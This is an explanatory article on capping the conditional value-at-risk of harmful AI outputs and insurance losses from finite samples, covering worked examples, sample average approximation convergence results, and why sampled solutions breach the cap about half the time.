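# Capping the tail risk of harmful AI outputs from finite samples: what sample average approximation of CVaR guarantees, and where it fails

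## What a cap on tail risk is and how a sample estimates it

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk as the average loss in the worst small fraction of cases, such as the worst 5% or 0.1%. The measure comes from finance, where a bank or an insurer can survive many small losses but not a rare ruinous one, and AI researchers have since applied it to the harmful outputs of language models. A cap on CVaR requires this average loss to stay at or below a fixed limit.

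Suppose a developer has run a model on several thousand test prompts, and graders have scored each output for harmfulness. The developer wants to claim that the worst outputs stay within a limit. That claim must cover future outputs, but the developer has only the graded ones. Rare harmful outputs matter when a model has many users, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful output, points to models with hundreds of millions of them. The average score can be a poor guide to these rare cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average, so training for a good average leaves a thin tail of severe outputs. Some training methods therefore now target CVaR directly.

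The loss L measures how bad one output is, with higher values being worse. For a confidence level α, such as 0.95, the tail fraction is 1−α. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss exceeds in at most a fraction 1−α of cases, and CVaR is the average loss in the worst fraction 1−α. The cap K is the largest CVaR the decision-maker will allow. A system complies when its true CVaR, under the distribution of cases that matters, is at most K.

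*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual confidence levels in finance. The levels for harmful AI outputs should be higher, since a model that gives one harmful answer in a hundred is hardly fit for release.

### The formula, and ten losses worked by hand

The definition of CVaR looks awkward to use, because one has to find the VaR first and then average everything beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this. For any threshold t, take the amount by which the loss exceeds t, counting zero where it does not, and write it (L−t)₊. Then

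$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{t}\left\{\,t+\frac{E[(L-t)_+]}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

The t that achieves the minimum is the VaR. Raising t by a tiny amount increases the first term by that amount. It also shrinks the excess of every case with a loss above t, which lowers the second term by the tiny amount times P(L > t)/(1−α). Raising t therefore reduces the sum as long as more than a fraction 1−α of cases lie above it, and stops reducing it once that fraction has fallen to 1−α, which happens at the VaR. There, the second term is the average amount by which the worst cases exceed the VaR, so adding the VaR back gives their average loss.

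Suppose ten outputs have grades of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. With α = 0.8, the tail is the worst two outputs. Their average is 8, and the formula should give the same number. Since the ten losses are equally likely, the quantity to minimise is t plus the total excess above t divided by 10 × 0.2 = 2.

| Threshold t | Total excess over t | t + excess/2 |
|---|---|---|
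| 0 | 23 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The minimum is 8, as expected. Every t from 3 to 6 attains it, because exactly two of the ten losses exceed t when 3 ≤ t < 6. The VaR is 3, the smallest t that attains the minimum.

If we raise α to 0.85, the tail shrinks to the worst 15% of the ten outputs, which is one and a half outputs. This problem arises because a finite sample consists entirely of atoms, which are single loss values with positive probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev first assumed there were no atoms. Three years later, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), they handled them by splitting the atom at the threshold. Here the tail takes all of the output with loss 10 and half of the output with loss 6, which gives (10 + 3)/1.5, or about 8.67. The formula gives the same result at t = 6, where the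 total excess is 4 and the value is 6 + 4/1.5. Two simpler methods give different answers, since averaging all losses at or above the VaR gives 8 and averaging only those strictly above it gives 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that when there are atoms, the split version behaves as a measure of risk should, but neither simpler method does.

The sample version of CVaR is therefore a weighted average of the worst losses in the sample. Going from the largest of the n losses to the smallest, each gets a weight of 1/(n(1−α)) until the weights add up to one, with the last weight reduced if necessary to make the total exactly one. In the example above, the 10 gets a weight of two thirds and the 6 gets one third. All other losses get zero weight, so changing one of them from 2 to 1 would not change the estimate.

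When n(1−α) is one or less, the sample CVaR puts all its weight on the single worst output, so it equals the sample maximum. At α = 0.999, this happens with any sample of up to 1,000 outputs.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, arrived at the same quantity by starting from the sample, and called it expected shortfall. The natural way to estimate the expected loss in the worst few per cent of cases from a large sample, they reasoned, is to sort the sample and average the worst few per cent. In a longer paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), they proved that for independent draws this average converges to the true value as the sample grows. The corresponding sample estimate of VaR may not converge, because it can keep jumping from one side to the other of a gap in the loss distribution at the relevant level.

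### Sample average approximation and the plug-in check

The true CVaR contains an expectation, E[(L−t)₊], over an unknown distribution, so the developer has to work from a sample. The standard assumption is that the sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. This is already a demanding condition. For example, a tester who takes fifty outputs from each of a hundred prompts does not have 5,000 independent draws from the distribution of outputs.

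Sample average approximation (SAA) is the method of replacing every expectation in an optimisation problem by its average over the sample, and then solving the problem that results. Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, call the original the "true" problem, to keep it apart from its sample counterpart. For CVaR the replacement gives

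$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\min_{t}\left\{\,t+\frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-t)_+\right\},$$

which is the weighted average of worst losses again. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, observe that with t near the VaR most terms in this sum are zero. The method pays for that in data: the sample it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−α).

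SAA was designed for choosing decisions as well as measuring their risk. Wang and Ahmed (2007), in *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs*, study the problem of picking an allocation x (such as how much of each stock to hold, or of each line of insurance) to minimise a cost f(x) while keeping the CVaR of the resulting loss at or below a cap K. The formula implies that the CVaR of x is at or below K exactly when some t satisfies t + E[(L−t)₊]/(1−α) ≤ K, so the optimiser can search over x and t together without computing a VaR. If the loss, the cost and the other constraints are all linear in x, the sample version becomes a linear program with one extra variable for each sampled case, which ordinary solvers handle well.

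A developer with one finished system has no x to choose, so the only minimisation left is over t. In the plug-in check, the tester plugs the sample into the definition of CVaR as though it were the distribution, and accepts the system if the result is at or below the cap. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, note that such an evaluation treats the estimated distribution as known. The check therefore makes no allowance for sampling error.

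### One harmful output in 10,000

In the simplest useful case, an output is either harmful, with loss 1, or harmless, with loss 0. Let p be the probability of harm, α = 0.999 and K = 0.1.

For t between 0 and 1, only harmful outputs exceed the threshold, each by 1−t, so the expression to minimise is

$$t+\frac{p(1-t)}{1-\alpha}=\frac{p}{1-\alpha}+t\left(1-\frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

This is a straight line in t. When p is at most 1−α the slope is zero or positive, so the lowest point of the line is at t = 0. Going below zero does not help, because there every output exceeds the threshold and the expression rises by α/(1−α) for each unit that t falls. Going above 1 only adds to t. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, and

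$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{p}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{for } p\le 1-\alpha.$$

If p is larger than 1−α, harmful outputs fill the whole tail and CVaR equals 1. A cap of 0.1 at α = 0.999 thus means p/0.001 ≤ 0.1, or p ≤ 1/10,000. The worst thousandth of a million outputs is a thousand outputs, and the cap lets at most a hundred of them be harmful. The rest are harmless outputs, which the definition takes from the large atom at zero to fill the tail. How strict this is depends on volume. A system exactly at the cap that produces 100 million outputs a day will produce about 10,000 harmful ones a day.

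The plug-in check only requires counting harmful outputs. With k harmful outputs among n, the sample CVaR is 1,000k/n (or 1, if that is smaller), and the system passes when k is at most n/10,000. In a sample of 10,000, one harmful output gives a sample CVaR of 0.1 and a pass, and two give 0.2 and a fail. In a smaller sample, the system passes only if no outputs are harmful. When one or two outputs decide the result, the check will fairly often pass a system whose true CVaR exceeds the cap or fail one whose true CVaR is within it.

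*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) derives the same relation for classifier errors, which are also either 0 or 1. It shows that once the best achievable error rate is below the tail fraction, minimising CVaR selects the same classifiers as minimising the plain error rate. For binary harm, CVaR is therefore just the harm rate on a different scale. A harm rate of "at most one in 10,000" sets the same limit as "a CVaR of 0.1 at the 99.9% level", so readers who find the first clearer can use it without losing information.

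### When harm has degrees

A cap on CVaR differs from a cap on the rate of harmful outputs when some harms are worse than others. Suppose two systems each produce one harmful output in 10,000, the first with loss 1 and the second with loss 50. Their rates are the same, but at α = 0.999 their CVaRs are 0.1 and 5. If the CVaR cap is 0.1, the first system meets it and the second exceeds it by a factor of fifty. Even an output that turns up once in a million can break the cap. If its loss is 1,000, it adds 1 to the CVaR, ten times the cap, and a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it.

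If losses are never negative and harm of every kind together is rarer than the tail fraction, then the VaR is zero, the minimum is again at t = 0, and CVaR equals E[L]/(1−α), the average loss times a constant. A cap on the mean could then replace the cap on CVaR, so the complaint about averages does not apply. CVaR differs from a rescaled mean in two situations. One is where very good outputs earn negative losses that can offset bad ones in the average, as with the reward scores used in fine-tuning. The other is where mild harm is common. A system with a loss of 0.01 on every output has the same mean as one with a loss of 10 on one output in a thousand, but the CVaR of the first is 0.01 and that of the second is 10.

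Evaluations that grade harm finely and use a modest confidence level tend to be of this second kind. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harm in language models, scores each model by the CVaR, at α = 0.95, of a loss that accumulates risk over bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic harm. Models with similar average risk had very different tail scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69, against 5.73 for DeepSeek-Chat and 5.99 for Mistral-Large. *SHARP* cautions that a model may score low because it refuses or deflects, rather than because it does the task safely. Even so, a more than threefold gap in tail scores between models with similar averages is good evidence that the choice of measure can change the ranking.

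### Why cap CVaR rather than VaR

A cap on VaR would be the older and more familiar rule, and industry regulations prescribe VaR as a risk measure. VaR's main defect is that it gives only the smallest loss in the tail. As Acerbi and Tasche complain, two portfolios can have the same VaR and very different losses beyond it. In the binary case at α = 0.999, VaR is 0 for every harm rate up to one in a thousand and 1 for every rate above that. A system that never causes harm and one that causes it in 9 of 10,000 outputs would therefore both satisfy a VaR cap of 0.1.

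The VaR of a sum of losses can also exceed the sum of their VaRs. If a product has two components that fail independently, each in 8 sessions out of 10,000 with a loss of 1 per failure, then each component alone has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.999. But about 16 sessions in 10,000 contain a failure of at least one component, which is more than the tail fraction, so the VaR of the whole product is 1. The CVaR of each component is 0.8, and that of the product is about 1.0, less than the sum of 1.6. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs, even when the loss distributions have atoms. Because CVaR also scales in proportion to the loss, it is convex in the loss, which means the CVaR of a weighted average of two losses is never more than the same weighted average of their CVaRs.

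If the loss is convex in the allocation, its CVaR is too, so an optimiser that finds a local minimum has found the global one. VaR computed from scenarios can have many local minima that are not global. CVaR's advantage holds for an insurer mixing lines of business, whose total loss is linear in the amounts held, but not for someone adjusting the weights of a neural network, because that loss is not convex in the weights.

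Choosing CVaR does not mean giving up the kind of promise that VaR was meant to deliver. A cap on CVaR implies the matching probability constraint: if CVaR is at or below K, then the loss exceeds K in at most a fraction 1−α of cases. The proof takes a few lines. Let t be the minimising threshold, so that t + E[(L−t)₊]/(1−α) ≤ K, and hence E[(L−t)₊] ≤ (1−α)(K−t). Every loss above K overshoots t by more than K−t, so the expected excess is at least (K−t) times P(L > K). Dividing by K−t leaves P(L > K) ≤ 1−α. (If t happens to equal K, the expected excess is zero and no loss exceeds K at all.)

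For this reason, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, treat a CVaR cap as a convex, conservative approximation of a probability constraint, which is often intractable. They consider a family of such approximations, each built from a convex function that lies above the step function equal to 0 within the limit and 1 over it, and find that CVaR gives the tightest bound in the family.

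Although the CVaR cap is the tightest in its family, it can still be much stricter than the probability constraint it replaces. In the binary case, the matching probability constraint allows harm in at most one output in 1,000, while the CVaR cap of 0.1 allows it in at most one in 10,000. Meeting the probability constraint therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the CVaR cap. A system that causes harm in exactly one output in 1,000 satisfies the probability constraint, but its CVaR is 1, the highest value possible for a binary loss.

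## Convergence and rate results for the capped allocation problem

Acerbi and Tasche proved that the sample CVaR of a fixed loss converges to the true CVaR as the number of independent draws grows. Using the same draws to choose an allocation requires a stronger result, because an optimiser picks the allocation that performs best on that particular sample, so sampling error affects the choice as well as the estimate. Lelong, Maume-Deschamps and Thevenot (2024), in *Sample Average Approximation for Portfolio Optimization under CVaR constraint*, prove that the optimum of the sampled problem still converges to the true optimum, and derive how quickly its value converges.

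Lelong and colleagues take their problem from European insurance. Solvency II requires an insurer to hold enough capital to meet its obligations over the next 12 months with a probability above 99.5%, which is a VaR requirement at α = 0.995. They replace VaR with CVaR and ask how much of each business line the insurer should hold.

### The problem and its sample version

Let X be the vector of returns that one unit of each business line earns over the year, and γ the vector of quantities held. The portfolio earns γᵀX, so its loss is −γᵀX. The insurer minimises the expected loss, which is the same as maximising the expected profit, subject to the cap:

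$$\min_{\gamma}\;E[-\gamma^{\top}X]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(-\gamma^{\top}X)\le K,\qquad \gamma^{\mathrm{low}}\le\gamma\le\gamma^{\mathrm{up}}.$$

The theorems also cover more general objectives. For instance, an insurer may add a charge of c times the CVaR to the loss to account for the cost of capital, with c usually 0.05.

The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev again lets the optimiser search for the allocation and the threshold together. With ζ as the threshold, define

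$$g(\gamma,\zeta)=\zeta+\frac{E[(-\gamma^{\top}X-\zeta)_+]}{1-\alpha}.$$

The smallest value of g over ζ is the CVaR, so the "lifted" problem searches over pairs (γ, ζ):

$$v^*=\min_{\gamma,\zeta}\;E[L(\gamma,\zeta,X)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\gamma,\zeta)\le K,$$

with the same bounds on γ and a suitable range for ζ. Here L is the loss with g written wherever the CVaR stood. This substitution is safe as long as a higher CVaR never improves the objective. If the cap binds, a pair (γ, ζ) solves the lifted problem exactly when γ solves the original one and ζ minimises g for that γ. If the cap has slack and the objective is the plain −γᵀX, many values of ζ will do equally well.

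Averages over N independent draws X⁽¹⁾, …, X⁽ᴺ⁾ then take the place of both expectations:

$$g_N(\gamma,\zeta)=\zeta+\frac{1}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(-\gamma^{\top}X^{(j)}-\zeta)_+,\qquad \ell_N(\gamma,\zeta)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(\gamma,\zeta,X^{(j)}).$$

The optimiser minimises ℓ_N subject to g_N ≤ K, and the minimum is v_N. Lelong and colleagues regard Wang and Ahmed's work as the closest to their own, but Wang and Ahmed's decision-maker knows the cost f(x) exactly and samples only the constraint. In the capped allocation problem the objective is sampled too, so one unlucky sample can distort both the profit and the risk.

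The proofs use nine numbered assumptions. They also require independent draws from one distribution, returns with a finite mean, closed and bounded ranges for γ and ζ, and at least one permitted choice that stays strictly below the cap.

| Assumption | Content | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | L is continuous and convex in (γ, ζ) | Convergence |
| P2 | The largest absolute value of L over all permitted choices has a finite mean | Convergence |
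| P3 | X has a density | Unique allocation |
| P4 | Every allocation that would be optimal without the cap breaks the cap | Unique allocation |
| P5 | The possible values of γᵀX form an interval | Unique threshold |
| P6 | The squared length of X has a finite mean | Rate |
| P7 | The square of the quantity in P2 has a finite mean | Rate |
| P8 | A change in (γ, ζ) changes L at most in proportion, by a random factor whose square has a finite mean | Rate |
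| P9 | The expected loss is differentiable | Rate |

For the plain objective −γᵀX, P1 and P2 hold whenever the returns have a finite mean, and P6 to P9 hold whenever they have a finite variance.

### Why the sampled optimum converges

Under P1 and P2, v_N converges to v\* with probability one as N grows. The greatest distance from any sample solution to its nearest true solution also shrinks to zero. The distance from a true solution to its nearest sample solution need not shrink to zero, because if the true problem has several solutions, the sample solutions may gather around just one of them.

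The proof starts with the difference between one allocation and all of them. For any single pair (γ, ζ), the ordinary law of large numbers makes g_N(γ, ζ) converge to g(γ, ζ). But an optimiser can end up wherever g_N happens to lie furthest below g, so the quantity that has to shrink is the largest gap over all permitted pairs,

$$\varepsilon_N=\sup_{(\gamma,\zeta)}|g_N(\gamma,\zeta)-g(\gamma,\zeta)|.$$

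A uniform law of large numbers guarantees this when the permitted set is closed and bounded, the function inside the average is continuous, and its largest absolute value has a finite mean. The same law applies to the objective. As written, the proof requires a limit on how much of each line the insurer can hold.

Next, take a sequence of pairs u_N that satisfy the sample cap and converge to a limit u. Each has g_N(u_N) ≤ K, so its true value g(u_N) is at most K + ε_N. As ε_N goes to zero, this gives g(u) ≤ K, so the limit satisfies the true cap. For any finite N, however, this bound allows u_N to exceed the true cap by as much as ε_N.

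The sample cap might also exclude the true optimum. When the cap binds, the optimum u\* has g(u\*) = K exactly, and in about half of all large samples g_N(u\*) will come out slightly above K. The optimiser then can't choose u\*, and the proof has to find a permitted substitute close to it. This is the reason for requiring a strictly feasible choice ū, one with slack s = K − g(ū) > 0. Consider the mixture that puts weight λ on ū and 1−λ on u\*. Because g is convex,

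$$g(\lambda\bar u+(1-\lambda)u^*)\le \lambda(K-s)+(1-\lambda)K=K-\lambda s.$$

The sample value of the mixture is at most ε_N higher, so the mixture satisfies the sample cap once λs ≥ ε_N, or λ ≥ ε_N/s. This minimum weight goes to zero with ε_N, so the substitute moves towards u\*. Lelong and colleagues reach the same conclusion by contradiction, but the direct calculation also shows that when the slack is small, the insurer has to mix in a lot of the safer allocation to satisfy a pessimistic sample.

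The substitute is feasible in the sampled problem, so v_N is at most the substitute's sampled loss, which converges to v\*. For the lower bound, the permitted set is closed and bounded, so any sequence of sample solutions has a convergent subsequence. Its limit respects the true cap, so its expected loss is at least v\*. The values v_N therefore converge to v\*, and any limit of sample solutions solves the true problem. For this last stage, Lelong and colleagues use a general theorem from a textbook by Shapiro, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński.

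Convergence can fail when no choice is strictly feasible. Suppose the bounds fix an insurer's only line at γ = 1, and the true CVaR at that quantity is exactly K. Then γ = 1 solves the true problem, but the sampled problem has no solution whenever the sample CVaR exceeds K. For a well-behaved loss, this happens in about half of samples however large N becomes, so v_N does not converge.

### Earlier asymptotic results

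In much of the earlier theory, CVaR is the quantity to minimise. Meng, Sun and Goh (2010), in *Stochastic optimization problems with CVaR risk measure and their sample average approximation*, minimise either one CVaR or a weighted sum of CVaRs at several confidence levels. They study stationary points, which satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be optimal. They show that, with probability one, any accumulation point of the sampled problem's stationary points is a stationary point of the true problem in a weak sense. Sun, Xu and Wang, in *Asymptotic Analysis of Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2012), instead put CVaR in the constraint, to approximate a limit on the probability that any of several requirements fails. They prove that optimal solutions and stationary points of the sampled problem converge to those of the true problem.

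Both papers describe convergence as exponentially fast. This is consistent with the square-root rate that Lelong and colleagues find, because the two rates measure different things. An exponential result bounds the probability that the error exceeds a fixed ε. Wang and Ahmed's version for a finite set of decisions contains the factor exp(−Nε²/2σ²), where σ² is the largest variance among the decisions, and for fixed ε this factor falls exponentially in N. Keeping the probability fixed instead requires holding Nε² fixed, so ε shrinks only like 1/√N.

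Wang and Ahmed assume for their exponential bound that the loss L has a finite moment generating function near zero. E[exp(sL)] must then be finite for small positive s, so the probability of a loss above x must fall at least exponentially in x. For the log-normal and Pareto distributions, both common in insurance, this expectation is infinite at every positive s. The convergence theorem of Lelong and colleagues requires only a finite mean, so it covers these losses, but it gives no probability for any particular N.

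Earlier papers also prove central limit theorems for related problems. *Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs* (Guigues, Krätschmer and Shapiro, 2016) derives them for a class of risk measures that includes CVaR, when the measure is in the objective, and uses them to test whether one problem has a better optimal value than another. *First order asymptotics of the sample average approximation method* (Krätschmer, 2021) drops the usual requirement that the loss be continuous in the decision, which extends the theory to problems where some decisions must be whole numbers. P1 excludes such problems.

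### When the solution is unique

The error in the optimal value shrinks like 1/√N even when the problem has several optima, but its limiting distribution may then not be normal. To get a normal limit, Lelong and colleagues first show that the optimum is unique. A cap on CVaR does not guarantee uniqueness, because CVaR isn't strictly convex. Scaling an allocation scales its CVaR by the same factor, so CVaR is linear along every ray from the origin.

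Lelong and colleagues begin with P4, which makes the cap bind, so every optimal allocation has a CVaR of exactly K. If an optimal allocation had a CVaR below K, the insurer could shift it towards an allocation that would be optimal without the cap. A small enough shift would keep the CVaR within K and, by convexity, lower the expected loss, which contradicts optimality.

If γ₁ and γ₂ are both optimal allocations, any mixture of them is also optimal and has a CVaR of K, so mixing them does not reduce tail risk. This requires both portfolios to have their worst outcomes in the same states of the world, since otherwise the gains of one would offset some of the losses of the other. Each portfolio's worst outcomes lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of returns. When X has a density, the two boundaries must coincide, so γ₁ is a multiple of γ₂. Both have the same positive CVaR, so the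 multiple is one and the allocations are identical.

The density assumption excludes duplicate lines. If two lines always earned the same return, every split of the insurer's holding between them would be equally good. The sampled problem would still converge to the right value, but the reported split could change from sample to sample.

The interval assumption, P5, makes the threshold ζ unique. A gap in the distribution of portfolio returns at the VaR would allow a range of minimising thresholds, as the gap between grades 3 and 6 did for the ten graded outputs. Lelong and colleagues consider gaps unrealistic for whole business lines, because a line pools many risks, so other losses fill any gap that one natural disaster might leave.

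### The rate and its variance

With a unique optimum u\* = (γ\*, ζ\*) and finite variances, √N(v_N − v\*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(L(u^*,X)+\lambda^*\,(G(u^*,X)-K)\bigr),\qquad G(u^*,X)=\zeta^*+\frac{(-\gamma^{*\top}X-\zeta^*)_+}{1-\alpha}.$$

The error in the optimal value therefore has a standard deviation of about σ/√N. Shapiro (2003) calls this rate "notoriously slow", because one more digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many draws.

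The number λ\* is the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, or its shadow price: the amount by which the optimal expected loss would fall if the regulator raised K by one unit. Its place in the formula follows from a first-order approximation,

$$v_N-v^*\approx\bigl[\ell_N(u^*)-\ell(u^*)\bigr]+\lambda^*\bigl[g_N(u^*)-g(u^*)\bigr],$$

where ℓ is the true expected loss. The first bracket is the sample's error about the average profit, and the second is its error about the tail. If the sample overstates the CVaR of γ\* by one unit, the optimiser has to cut risk as though the cap were one unit lower, and each unit costs λ\*. The sample also shifts the chosen allocation a little, but near an optimum such a shift has no first-order effect on the value. Both brackets are averages of N independent terms, so the ordinary central limit theorem gives the variance. With a slack cap λ\* would be zero, and only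 the error about the average would remain.

The proof needs λ\* to be unique. To show this, Lelong and colleagues use a business line that affects the expected loss and whose optimal quantity lies strictly between its bounds. If every line that affects the expected loss sits at a bound, they cannot show uniqueness, and they exclude this case "because it is unlikely". They reason that each allocation can be optimal for at most one value of the cap K, so an arbitrarily small change in K would move at least one line off its bound.

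An example with two lines shows what happens there. Suppose line A earns more per unit of added tail risk than line B, and the insurer may hold at most 10 units of each. As K rises from a low level, the insurer first adds A, and turns to B only when A reaches 10. At the cap where A is full and B is still at zero, lowering K by one unit loses some of A's profit, while raising it by one unit adds only a smaller profit from B. Any shadow price between these two amounts satisfies the optimality conditions. Overestimating the CVaR therefore lowers v_N by more than an equal underestimate raises it, and the error in v_N follows a lopsided distribution instead of a normal one.

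The exclusion is reasonable for the theorem, since a cap set without regard to the bounds will almost never fall exactly on such a corner. In practice, though, if the cap is near a corner, the errors will look lopsided until N is large enough to make the sampling error in the CVaR small compared with the distance from K to the corner.

### Five Gaussian lines

When the returns are jointly normal and none of the bounds is binding, the optimum has an explicit formula, so the sampled solutions can be compared with the exact one. Lelong and colleagues use five lines with mean returns of 1 and a randomly chosen covariance matrix, and set α = 0.99 and K = 100. The exact optimal allocation is 15.1, 12.6, 12.6, 8.7 and 4.0 units of the lines, with an expected loss of v\* = −52.96 (a profit of 52.96). For a given N, they then solve the sampled problem on 5,000 independent samples.

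At N = 100,000 they find errors of about 1% in the optimal value and 2% in each component of the allocation, and consider these acceptable. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the spread of the errors falls with a slope of −0.5, as a square-root rate requires. They estimate σ from the variance formula at 149.9. The 1% figure follows directly:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}=\frac{149.9}{\sqrt{100{,}000}}\approx0.47,\qquad\frac{0.47}{52.96}\approx0.9\%.$$

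With N = 1,000 the same calculation gives 149.9/31.6 ≈ 4.74, or about 9% of the optimal value. These are standard deviations, so roughly a third of samples will produce larger errors.

The 5,000 runs themselves had a standard deviation of 160.3 after multiplication by √N, 7% above the estimate. Working out the formula exactly accounts for most of the gap. The CVaR of a normal loss at α = 0.99 is its mean plus 2.665 standard deviations, so the optimal portfolio's loss has a standard deviation of (100 + 52.96)/2.665 ≈ 57.4. The shadow price is also easy to find. With no binding bounds, doubling the cap doubles every holding and the profit, so each unit of cap is worth 52.96/100 ≈ 0.53. Putting these into the variance formula gives

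$$\sigma^2\approx57.4^2\times(1+1.06+5.90),\qquad\sigma\approx162.$$

So the theory agrees with the simulation to within about 1%. The quoted 149.9 was probably a noisy estimate, because a variance that depends mostly on the worst 1% of cases takes many draws to estimate well. In the bracket, the 1 comes from uncertainty about the average profit, the 5.90 from uncertainty about the tail, and the 1.06 from the correlation between the two. Nearly three quarters of the variance in the optimal value is therefore due to the cap. An insurer that had to estimate only the average profit of this portfolio would have a σ of 57.4.

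The sampled problem also slightly overstates the profit attainable within the cap. The scaled errors average −9.15, which at N = 100,000 corresponds to an overstatement of about 0.03. This bias is too large to be chance over 5,000 runs, since the standard error of the average is only about 2.3, but it is tiny compared with the scaled errors' spread of 160.

In a second experiment, three of the five lines are at their bounds. The profit falls to 48.97, and the scaled spread rises to about 227, which corresponds to 1.5% of the value at N = 100,000. The errors in the value still look normal, as the theorem predicts, but the errors in one of the two free quantities fit a normal curve less well. No theorem here covers how the errors in the quantities are distributed, because the theorems prove a rate for the value but only convergence for the allocation.

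### Heavier tails

Normal returns are an easy test, so Lelong and colleagues also try a mixture closer to real insurance. Two lines have generalised Pareto losses, two have log-normal losses and one has normal losses, all shifted to a mean return of 1. The lines are joined in three ways: independently, with a Gaussian copula that has a random correlation matrix, and with a Clayton copula, which makes large losses tend to occur together. A copula is a rule for combining separate distributions into a joint one. With α = 0.99, K = 100 and a million draws, the optimal expected profits are as follows.

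| Dependence between lines | Profit, no binding bounds | Profit, with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian copula | 17.7 | 13.4 |
| Clayton copula | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The solutions look sensible. In the independent case without bounds, the line with the lowest standalone CVaR gets the largest share and the line with the highest gets almost nothing. The Gaussian copula includes negative correlations, which the optimiser exploits until a bound on one of the best diversifying lines prevents it. But Lelong and colleagues report only the solutions for this case, without repeated runs or error rates, so the experiment does not test the square-root rate where the tails are heavy.

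The test would have been demanding because the heaviest-tailed line only narrowly meets the condition for the rate. Its Pareto shape parameter is 0.45, and the variance is finite only below 0.5. With a parameter of 0.6, the mean would still be finite and the sampled optimum would still converge, but σ would be infinite and the σ/√N rule would no longer apply.

Even at 0.45, an accurate estimate needs many draws. The CVaR of one unit of this line is 27.05, and its sample estimate has a standard deviation of about 479/√N, or 1.8% of the CVaR at a million draws, compared with 0.18% for the normal line. The Pareto line therefore needs around ninety times as many draws for the same relative accuracy, and the normal approximation also becomes accurate slowly when the variance is so close to infinite. The convergence theorem holds under "very mild assumptions", but these are not enough to expect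 the 1% error of the Gaussian example at N = 100,000.

### Where the draws come from

The theorems hold for any independent draws from the true distribution, real or simulated. In practice the draws must be simulated, because each loss covers a year of business and no insurer has 100,000 years of records under constant conditions. The draws therefore come from the insurer's own model, and the sampled problem converges to the best allocation for that model. If the model is right, greater accuracy requires only more computing time, and the examples here took a few seconds each.

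In the mixed experiment, changing the Gaussian copula to the Clayton copula lowers the optimal profit by a third, even though the distribution of each line stays the same. By comparison, the sampling error at a million draws is probably no more than a few per cent. An insurer that simulates with the wrong copula will still see its solution converge as N grows, so it can't detect the mistake by checking convergence.

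### How far the chosen allocation breaks the cap

The rate theorem describes the error in v_N, the expected loss obtained from the sampled problem. A regulator would care more about the true CVaR of the chosen allocation. Lelong and colleagues prove no rate for that, but the same reasoning gives an approximate answer in the Gaussian example.

The optimiser raises the sample CVaR to K, because extra risk brings extra profit. The true CVaR of the chosen allocation is therefore K minus the sampling error at that allocation. For large N the chosen allocation is close to γ\*, so the error is close to the error at γ\*, which is an average of N independent copies of G(u\*, X) minus its mean. The excess of the loss over the VaR is zero in 99% of cases and has a standard deviation of about 2.63, which becomes 263 after division by 1−α = 0.01. The true CVaR therefore varies around K with a standard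 deviation of about 263/√N, and because the errors are roughly symmetric, it exceeds K in about half of all samples.

| Draws N | Cases in the worst 1% | Standard deviation of the optimal value | Standard deviation of the true CVaR around K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.74 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.50 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

More draws make breaches of the cap smaller, but the chance of a breach stays near one half. Exceeding the cap by 8% would be unremarkable at N = 1,000 and practically impossible at N = 1,000,000. In small samples the chance of a breach is likely to be higher than one half, because the optimiser tends to pick allocations whose tail the sample understates. The figures for N = 1,000 are also rough, because only ten draws determine the whole tail.

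The problem is common to all sampled constraints. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) explains that the true mean of any constraint can lie on either side of its sample average with substantial probability, so decisions near the edge of the sample's feasible region may well violate the true constraint. By P4, the solution of the capped allocation problem lies exactly on that edge. Tightening the cap in the sampled problem would help, and finite-sample feasibility bounds, unlike a limit theorem, can give the amount of tightening needed.

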